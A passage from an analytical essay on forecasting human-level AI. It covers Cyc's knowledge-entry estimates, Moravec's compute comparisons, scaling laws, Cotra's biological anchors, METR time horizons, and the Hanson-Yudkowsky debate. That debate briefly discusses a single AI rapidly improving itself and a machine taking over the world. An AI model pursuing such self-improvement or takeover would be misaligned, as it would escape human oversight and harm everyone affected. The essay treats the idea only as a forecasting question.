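4. Nobody can be in two places at once, and Wellington was not on St Helena. He did not witness the death, so he must have heard of it.
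5. News of an event arrives after the event. Wellington was therefore alive after Napoleon's death, as step 1 required.

Each step is trivial for a person, but the engine can take it only because someone has written the rule. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, though, nobody would expect Wellington to hear about it. To explain the difference, the team had to enter facts about fame, curiosity and people's wish to seem important by passing on news.

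More knowledge also brings back the problem of search, because a million entries allow up to a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of them. Lenat's engineers dealt with this by adding fast engines for particular kinds of question, and eventually had more than 1,100. They found that the most general engine was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and they switched it off in 2010.

### Why exceptions multiply the work

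Almost every piece of common sense has exceptions. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. However, a surgeon may see a heart during an operation, and nobody can see noses in the dark. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as true by default and places each one in one or more contexts, which are sets of shared assumptions. The ordinary context assumes, among other things, that there is enough light and that people can see.

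Contexts keep contradictory statements apart, so Cyc can store both the statement that vampires do not exist and the statement that they prowl at night in certain novels. But contexts also add a lot of work, because someone has to identify the hidden assumptions behind each assertion, choose its context, and write rules for using it safely in other contexts. By 2010 Cyc had over 20,000 contexts, and a trained person could spend several minutes choosing the right one.

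Cyc's builders also gave up their original scheme for handling uncertainty, which gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. Dozens of people were making up these numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The builders replaced most of the numbers with statements that one assertion is more likely than another, and had the program weigh arguments for and against a conclusion.

Occasionally one general rule could replace many specific ones. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and stating separately that surgeons are rarely masons, doctors are rarely plumbers and so on would have taken roughly a million rules. Cyc instead used a single rule that two occupations are likely to be independent unless one is a special case of the other. For this reason Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. That is reasonable, but it makes the number an awkward basis for a forecast.

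### A forecast by division

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected progress in three stages. People would enter knowledge by hand for about a decade. Once the program held enough knowledge, it would learn more by reading than from hand entry, and after roughly another decade its knowledge would have human breadth and depth. It would then go beyond what people know by doing its own research. Counting from 1984, the second stage should have begun in the mid-1990s and ended in the mid-2000s.

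The length of the first stage comes from a simple division:

years needed = required stock ÷ (number of people × entries per person per year)

The 1985 plan estimated the knowledge needed at about 30,000 encyclopedia articles, most of them one paragraph long. At a paragraph a day and 200 working days a year, that is 150 person-years of work. Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated it at just under a million frames, each roughly a concept with its main facts. They expected the work to take 200 person-years and cost $50 million, which implies 5,000 frames per person per year and a team of about 20.

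They had three estimates that all came to about a million. Cyc's own figure was 30,000 articles times 30 frames each. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky supposed that people store four new memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which over 200,000 hours makes 800,000. The three methods count different things, and two of them depend on a guessed multiplier, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If people stored 40 memories an hour, Minsky's method would give 8 million.

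No one knew what share of human knowledge a program needed before it could learn by reading. Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed 20 to 50%. They had no data, so they based the guess on the assumption that useful analogies were spread evenly over everything people know.

Lenat and colleagues also assumed that they would eventually run out of new common sense to enter. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they expected this to fall to about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need only 3,000 new entries, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article.

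Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge was needed kept growing. In *CYC-O*, an interview from the 1990s, WIRED asked him why the number of rules he thought necessary had gone from 1 million to 2 million and then 4 million. He answered that his team had drastically underestimated how ambiguous people are, and that another 20 to 40 million things had to go in over the following decade.

Lenat's figures for 1995 give a rate to go with these totals. A person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written assertions, or 10,000 per person per year. Suppose that 20 people had worked at that rate from 1984, and that each of the "things" takes one assertion:

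| Required stock | Person-years | Years for 20 people | Finished in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 5 | 1989 |
| 2 million | 200 | 10 | 1994 |
| 4 million | 400 | 20 | 2004 |
| 24 million | 2,400 | 120 | 2104 |
| 44 million | 4,400 | 220 | 2204 |

The rate of work is the same in every row. A team that planned to spend five years entering a million assertions would need another 15 years if the total required turned out to be 4 million. More people or better tools would shorten the time, but a forecaster who does not know the number of assertions required to within a factor of forty cannot predict how long the work will take with any more precision.

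### What Cyc became

By 1995 the time had come for Cyc to learn by reading, and Lenat wrote that it was moving towards this. He had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he expected Cyc to reach 100 million assertions by 2007 with help from internet volunteers. He thought a typical person knows about that many. In 2015 he considered the groundwork for independent learning 95% complete, and in 2016 he told a journalist that Cyc was essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge.

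According to a history by Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. That is four times the money and ten times the labour that Lenat and Feigenbaum had forecast for the first stage. The million frames they planned would each have held several assertions, so the sizes are hard to compare exactly, but Cyc had clearly reached roughly the planned scale. Even so, Liu found no sign of the breakthrough that Lenat had repeatedly predicted.

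Cyc did find paying customers. From 1995 Lenat ran it through a company, Cycorp, which for some years earned much of its income from American military and intelligence agencies. Its products included a database of terrorist groups and attacks that analysts could query. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another use at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors seeking patients for clinical studies could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). Cyc was meant to return the right patients, along with its chain of reasoning for each.

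Lenat said that the clinic's system needed 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. If so, broad knowledge was reused in a specialised field, as the breadth hypothesis predicts. But the figure comes from Cyc's own maker, and Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic methods, observed in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do.

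The evidence is clearer on how hard it was to enter knowledge. Stephen Reed managed Cycorp's part of a military research programme meant to let specialists in other fields add to Cyc quickly. He recalled that the tools satisfied the sponsor but never met Cycorp's hopes, because the specialists still needed help from the company's engineers. The rate of entry therefore still depended on a few trained people.

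### Whether Cyc's symbols meant anything

Some critics thought Cyc would have failed at any size. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that they went straight from broad intuitions about intelligence to the details of a program, skipping difficult questions such as what a concept is and how a symbol comes to stand for something. Smith held that meaning depends on context and on what people do with their words. An encyclopedia's statements about water are about water only because its readers drink water, wash in it and get wet. He thought Cyc's symbols would likewise depend on its users for their meaning.

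Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer was to describe perception, movement and emotion in enough detail for the program to reason about people who have them. These descriptions would help the program answer questions about drinking, but they do not meet Smith's objection, because they are more symbols.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued over Cyc in 2008. Yudkowsky admired Lenat's earlier program, Eurisko, but thought Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc. In a post called "I Heart Cyc", a chapter of their published debate, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's reason for changing course, which Hanson found plausible. He accepted that people could quarrel with Cyc's choice of logic, source material or secrecy, but thought any project so large would attract such complaints, and that nobody else had assembled anything close to it in size and integration.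 Still, he saw little in Cyc to suggest that human-level AI was near, because it held such a small fraction of common sense.

Yudkowsky replied that one could test a program by replacing every English name in it with a random label and seeing what it can still do. Deep Blue would play chess as before, since nothing in its play depends on calling a piece a "bishop". Yudkowsky thought Cyc would keep a little knowledge of logic and counting but none of the real world. On this view, Cyc's apparent knowledge came from people who read words such as "Death" and "Napoleon" and supplied the meaning themselves.

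In the Wellington example, the engine would go through the same five steps under this test and reach the same conclusion, because it never used the English names. But there would be no way to tell that the conclusion is about Wellington. Hanson answered that the test was unfair to a system that can act only through conversation, since a person could not converse either if every word they spoke or heard were swapped for a random one. He was right that this would show nothing about how much the person knew. But the person could still find the kitchen and make tea, while Cyc had no abilities outside conversation.

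### Did knowledge fail, or typing?

Language models have since provided a test of Lenat's assumptions that neither side expected. They learn from text, without anyone entering facts about statues or noses. In 1995 Lenat wrote that statistics could not settle what "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", or in the same sentence with "feared" changed to "advocated". By 2019, language models given extra training on such puzzles were answering more than 90% correctly on a standard test, as Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

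This counts heavily against the claim that people must write down a large stock of common sense before a machine can learn from text. During the debate, Hanson had predicted that programs able to use Cyc's tidy database would arrive well before programs able to use ordinary human writing, but the programs that could use ordinary writing came first. Lenat and Feigenbaum had included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of researchers' idle wishes.

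A weaker version of Lenat's vicious circle is still true. He and Feigenbaum wrote that we should not expect a program that knows little to learn a lot quickly, and language models do learn slowly at first. They need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a person could learn without most of it. But it was a mistake to assume that slow learning was hopeless, because computers could make up for it by processing more text.

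The knowledge principle itself has done better. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but treated how to encode it as a separate question. Language models are consistent with this view, since they are useful across so many subjects largely because of what they have absorbed about each. But besides knowledge, they needed new neural network designs and training methods, which Lenat and Feigenbaum's bolder hypothesis had said would be unnecessary.

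Language models bear on Yudkowsky's test too. Before training, software converts the text into numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so whatever the model learns about "Napoleon" comes from how that label occurs among the others. A symbol therefore does not need a suggestive English name to become useful. Cyc's assertions also linked its symbols to one another, but there were far fewer links, and someone had to think of each one and write it. Smith's objection is harder to dismiss, since a model trained only on text also has no direct experience of physical events such as getting wet.

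Hand-written knowledge still has one practical advantage. When Cyc gives a wrong answer, an engineer can trace the steps, find the faulty assertion and correct it, which nobody can yet do reliably with a neural network. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two, with a language model supplying breadth and fluency and a system like Cyc checking the reasoning. Even then, most of the knowledge would come from text, and its supply would depend on data and compute rather than on how fast people can write assertions.

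## Intelligence as learning with enough computation

Enormous amounts of computation allowed language models to learn from text much of what Lenat's team had tried to write by hand. A few researchers had long expected AI to arrive roughly this way. In their view, intelligence is what a fairly simple learning process produces when it has enough computing power, which is the main thing AI has lacked.

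### Moravec's comparison of computers with brains

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who studied under John McCarthy at Stanford, came to this view by trying to make a computer see. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that the laboratory's computer was far too slow for even basic stereo vision in real time. He therefore disagreed with McCarthy, who thought the field lacked only ideas.

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and thought that electronics could close the gap in a decade. He compared AI to flight, which is very difficult with a weak engine, but "with enough power anything will fly". He still expected researchers to need ideas, but thought they would find them sooner if they could try many clumsy schemes and compare the results.

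*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned reply in McCarthy's computer files, doubts that the ideas of the time would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. It also proposes a test. If power were all that was missing, the laboratory's computer could demonstrate machine vision by running for long enough. By Moravec's own figures, it should have been able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about two days.

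Researchers in 1976 had no program that would have passed this test at any speed, so they lacked more than computing power. But the test does not weaken Moravec's point about experiments. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can try very few schemes, and training a program on a million pictures would take about 5,000 years.

Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

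1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

The weakest step is the third, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful calculation per unit of volume as the retina. Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of about 3 trillion ordinary instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, and he could have found a tenth or a hundredth just as plausible.

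He also thought the early predictions had failed because AI researchers had hardly begun to get the computing power they needed. Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions a second, because the field's budgets shrank and more groups shared them.

His own forecasts changed a good deal over the years:

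| When he made it | Brain's power (operations a second) | Machine that would match it | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | A project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories receive | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

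The second forecast was right about the hardware. By 1998 the largest supercomputers could perform a few trillion operations a second, more than Moravec had once thought a brain needed. No human-level AI followed, but by then he had raised his estimate a hundredfold, and nobody was using those machines to build a mind. The last forecast is also close to coming true, since a graphics card for computer games now performs about 10¹⁴ simple operations a second and costs one or two thousand dollars. But enough computing power does not by itself make a machine intelligent, and in *Rise of the Robots* Moravec allowed until 2050 for robots with such computers to start rivalling people.

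He predicted more accurately how programs would change. He noticed that the best programs on weak machines were hand-crafted, and that programs that learned replaced them as machines grew faster. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers were about ten times as fast, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. He also expected large computers to do the training once, after which people could copy the results into many smaller machines.

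### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), generalized this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from seventy years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving, while a method that depends on its designers' knowledge of a task soon reaches a limit.

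His examples come from four fields. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods in the 1970s beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later beat those statistical methods. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that searched for edges and simple shapes, then replaced them with networks that learn what to look for.

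Sutton calls the lesson bitter because building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later holds the work back. He advises researchers to build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. In the terms used earlier, people should supply a simple architecture, and the machine should acquire the content. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as compute grows. His essay gives no date for human-level AI, and he has since criticised language models, so he should not be counted among those who expect AGI simply from making them larger.

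Sutton's cases are real, but he chose them, and they relied less purely on computation than he suggests. Moravec noted that Deep Blue also used a large database of openings and endgames, and rules for scoring positions that its builders had tuned with grandmasters' help. He thought computer chess had needed a handful of good ideas and a store of past analysis as well as ten million times as much search.

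Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had moved rather than disappeared. Image-labeling networks were a celebrated success of learning, but people had designed their first layers to treat an object the same wherever it appears in the picture. People also chose each network's structure and training routine, and put their knowledge into the labels of huge training sets. Brooks thought it "sleight of hand" to leave out this work.

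Brooks also thought the networks lacked some abilities they needed. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light, but a network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. And he objected to the resources the networks required. Training was becoming too expensive for universities, progress in chips was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. His own lesson was that one should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

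Some of Brooks's argument has aged badly. Image networks introduced in 2020 have much less built-in structure than the kind he described, and with enough training images they matched or beat it. The expense did not stop the largest companies either. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that over a decade, spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the compute each dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year.

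But their figures support Brooks's main point, that people still contribute a great deal of ingenuity. They estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small improvements. Multiplying the three rates gives growth by a factor of about 11 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), and algorithms account for about 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Sutton could accept this, because most of these improvements make learning more efficient in general and contain no knowledge of chess or speech. He and Brooks disagree about whether designers should also build in facts about the world, such as how colour behaves under changing light.

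### What a scaling law predicts

The bitter lesson includes no estimate of how much a system improves with more compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as the model grows. Their result encouraged the scaling hypothesis, the claim that networks of much the same design will keep gaining general abilities as they are made larger and trained on more data with more compute.

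Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). For each token, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given to the token that actually came next.
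- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, which are mostly its connection strengths.
- D is the number of tokens of training text.
- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and B set the size of the errors due to a limited model and limited data.
- a and b set how quickly those two errors shrink as N and D grow.

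Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla. It took about as much compute to train as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The example below uses their constants, which are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

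| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^a | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| B/D^b | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Loss, L | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but its extra text lowers the loss by more. The formula also shows diminishing returns. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its text would need about a hundred times the compute, and its loss would be 1.886. The avoidable part of the loss, everything above E, would fall by a little over half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

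The formula's constants are hard to fit accurately. Besiroglu and colleagues had to read 240 data points off a published chart, and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding made the fit worse. The original constants implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, which is close to what the corrected constants imply. Forecasters also need to extrapolate beyond the compute of the models used to fit the formula, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts less well the further they extrapolate.

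### Why lower error does not say which abilities appear

By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, so the typical probability it gives to the correct next token is about 13.9%, compared with about 13.5% for Gopher. Yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher, a gain that nobody could have predicted from the difference in loss.

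One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by getting slightly better at punctuation, celebrity names or algebra, and the average doesn't show which. Very little text contains algebra, so a model could improve greatly at it with hardly any change in the loss.

Another reason is that many tasks require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the task about 0.5% of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Smooth improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret such jumps.

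The formula also leaves out the training that developers give language models after the prediction stage. Genewein and colleagues accept that scaling laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges, but they leave open how ability depends on compute in the long run. Exponential growth in compute gives only linear progress if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute, but it gives exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to compute.

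### How compute becomes a date

A forecaster who is willing to name the amount of compute that AGI requires can get a date with one line of arithmetic:

years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute used now) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Suppose the largest training run now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that this number grows fivefold a year. If AGI requires 10³⁰ operations, that is 2,000 times as many, and the wait is log 2,000 ÷ log 5 = 3.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 4.7 years. If it requires 10³⁵, the wait is about 11.9 years. Raising the requirement by a factor of 100,000 therefore delays the date by only about seven years.

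The growth rate matters just as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, the two waits would lengthen to 5.5 and 13.8 years. The slowest rate in the table below applies if spending stops growing and only hardware improves. The fastest is their cautious figure for "effective compute", which also counts better algorithms.

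| Operations required | 1.5-fold a year | Fivefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 18.7 years | 4.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10³⁵ | 47.1 years | 11.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 10⁴¹ | 81.2 years | 20.5 years | 14.3 years |

Some of these waits are too short to be possible in practice. Reaching 10³⁵ in 11.9 years means multiplying compute by 200 million. Cheaper hardware would multiply the compute each dollar buys by about 120 in that time, so spending on a single training run would have to rise about 1.6 million times. Even if a run costs only $100 million today, it would then cost $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A forecaster who expects the higher thresholds to be reached so soon has to count on better algorithms.

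Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for what is now Coefficient Giving, is the best-known attempt to estimate the compute required. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. She then asked how much computation it would take to train a machine, whereas Moravec had asked how fast a machine must run to match a brain.

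She used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The smallest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. The largest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which she put at around 10⁴¹ operations. Her estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain fell between the two. They depended on how much experience the network would need, and especially on how long it would have to act before getting feedback on how well it had done.

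Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithms. This gave a probability of transformative AI by each year, reaching 50% by about 2050. Two years later she moved her own 50% date to about 2040.

The anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on their weights, which are matters of judgement. The lifetime anchor has already had a rough test. Taken literally, its figure of 10²⁴ operations is only about twice what Chinchilla took to train, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is 500 times larger. Developers have passed the lifetime figure without producing anything as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. This weakens Cotra's forecast only slightly, because she had given that anchor little weight.

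### Yudkowsky's objection and the answers to it

In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021 about how AI would develop, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the whole method rested on a false comparison. He used energy as an example. People know in some detail how brains and computers use power, he said, so nobody would estimate the watts an AI needs from the watts a brain uses. Brooks's figures for a brain and a self-driving car show how far apart the two amounts of power can be. Yudkowsky thought the comparison seems more reasonable for computation only because people know so little about how a brain uses it or how a future AGI would, and that anyone who learned the details would stop expecting the numbers to match.

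Ngo replied that learning more details does not always change a person's view in the direction Yudkowsky expected. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would advance suddenly because humans had. After looking into how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, he decided that a sharp shift in culture was part of the cause, and that nothing like it would happen in AI training. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages of its own, such as the ability to run more and more of it. Ngo objected that it was hard to improve a trained network by giving it more compute while it worked. Yudkowsky said that a better design would probably replace one with this limitation.

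Yudkowsky was right on that point. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and these models do better when they have more compute for reasoning. This also makes the anchors harder to use, because an estimate of training compute leaves out the compute a system uses each time it works on a problem.

Another answer is to treat the anchors as upper limits rather than targets. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind selection. If 10⁴¹ operations were enough for that, people who can design and test programs deliberately should need no more, whether or not the result works like a brain. The comparison with watts does not refute this argument. But the limit is very high, and the 10⁴¹ figure covers only the animals' nervous systems, not the world they lived in, which a computer would also have to simulate or replace.

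Yudkowsky did not offer a better estimate. He said he had specific ideas for building AGI by means other than adding layers to a network, but he would not describe them because he thought it harmful to publish a correct theory. Readers therefore can't check whether those ideas would take more or less compute than the anchors imply.

Yudkowsky did make part of his view testable. He granted that the language model GPT-3 was some evidence for those who expected a lot from scaling, since one of them, Dario Amodei, had more or less predicted it. But he suspected that such training, without much general intelligence, would reach its limits below the scientific ability of even an unintelligent person. Ngo called that a strong prediction. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have since written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in a form a computer can check. Either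 Yudkowsky underestimated what such training can do, or it produces more general intelligence than he expected. Neither possibility shows that Cotra's numbers were right, because a method can go further than its critics thought and still need an unknown amount of compute to reach AGI.

### Extrapolating from results

Forecasters can extrapolate from what AI systems can do, which avoids guessing the compute required. The most widely used measure is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.

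METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

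The choice of rate makes a large difference. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that takes ten months, and at 196 days it takes nearly two years.

The measurements are also becoming less certain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites an earlier METR estimate of just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's January estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but METR warned there that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR described its figures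 for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. The trend may have continued since then, but METR would need longer tasks to show it.

Forecasters who extrapolate from results still have to judge what counts as AGI. They must decide how long the horizon needs to be, whether succeeding half the time is good enough, and whether software tasks can stand in for other work. The AI Futures Project, for example, has used the demanding target of AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

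Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based forecasts now centre on the 2030s, and that expert surveys and prediction markets have also moved towards earlier dates. They think that trends in compute, investment and scaling are evidence about the future. But they note that hardly any AGI forecasts have come due, so nobody knows how accurate these methods are, and that few people outside the groups making the most influential models have tested them.

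## A few deep insights or many small improvements

Someone who forecasts AI from compute assumes that researchers will keep finding ways to use it. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several years about how many ideas researchers still need. Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights could be enough, and Hanson that AI would require a lot of accumulated knowledge. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008, a transcript of a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and some later summaries.

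Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson would name a decade for human-level AI, but both thought the economy would grow much faster once it arrived. They disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself until it far surpassed everyone else, within weeks or even hours, which he called "foom". Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the economy around them to speed up together.

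### Thousands of insights, or about ten

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve one another, keeps the best versions to itself, and plans to keep doing this until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext (linked text, as on the web) and videoconferencing. Engelbart understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, long before most people did, but his tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few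 more key ideas would have changed this. He thought tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

He took the same view of minds. In 2011 he imagined someone building a new city in the desert with better roads, pipes and subways than New York's. He predicted that few people would move there, because a city's appeal comes mostly from having lots of people in it doing specific things. He thought a mind is likewise powerful mainly because it holds a great deal of knowledge and many routines and strategies.

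Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project lacked the most important ingredient, because better tools helped the team work but did not improve the brains that designed the tools. An AI, by contrast, could use its discoveries to redesign the program that made them.

In 2011 he also estimated how many discoveries people would need to build such an AI. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which he thought at least 90% was junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to build the whole body as well as the brain. He inferred that the brain's design probably did not involve a thousand deep principles. He then compared what an encyclopedia of cognitive science already explained with what it left open, counting in units the size of Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. He estimated "about ten more insights", ruling out one and a thousand and thinking a hundred unlikely.

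Yudkowsky admitted that this was closer to intuition than measurement. The genome limits how much design a newborn's brain can contain, but a short design can still be very hard to discover. It also leaves out everything the brain later learns, which was the part Hanson cared about.

Later in the same debate, Yudkowsky gave a figure of "one or two" in answer to a different question. Hanson had said that an AI starting with little knowledge would need many architectural advantages to outcompete the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough, because he believed a small change in architecture had put humans so far ahead of chimpanzees. Hanson attributed more of that lead to culture.

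### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept confusing whether an AI could be vastly more capable than people with whether one project could build it alone. Hanson agreed that an AI could be that capable, and had no doubt that a room-sized machine from a thousand years in the future could take over the present world. But he thought many people would develop such a machine together, by slowly accumulating improvements.

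His reason was that improvements spread. A programming language with many users gets better faster than one with few, because more people help to improve it. Software companies know that departing staff will take secrets with them, but they still move to Silicon Valley because they gain from other firms' leaks. A project that works alone loses these gains, so it would need some huge advantage of its own to compensate. Yudkowsky expected the first such AI to be a one-off prototype from a research project, which might use a lot of other people's published work. He told the audience that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish.

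Yudkowsky also expected a threshold. An AI that lacked one vital component might be nearly useless, and the project that added it would jump ahead of the others. He compared this to dialling a phone number, which does not partly work when 90% of the digits are right. Hanson accepted that this could happen with a computer simulation of a scanned human brain, which does nothing useful until its makers get almost everything right and then works as well as a person. If computing were cheap by then, they could run a great many copies at once.

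### What the count implies for the date

The number of missing insights also affects how precisely anyone can predict a date. Suppose that insights arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of r a year, and that human-level AI needs k of them. The average wait is then k/r years. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that average, is √k/r. The rates in this table are invented:

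| Insights needed | Rate of arrival | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One every 5 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 10 | One every 5 years | 50 years | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 20 a year | 50 years | 1.6 years |
| 5,000 | 100 a year | 50 years | 0.7 years |

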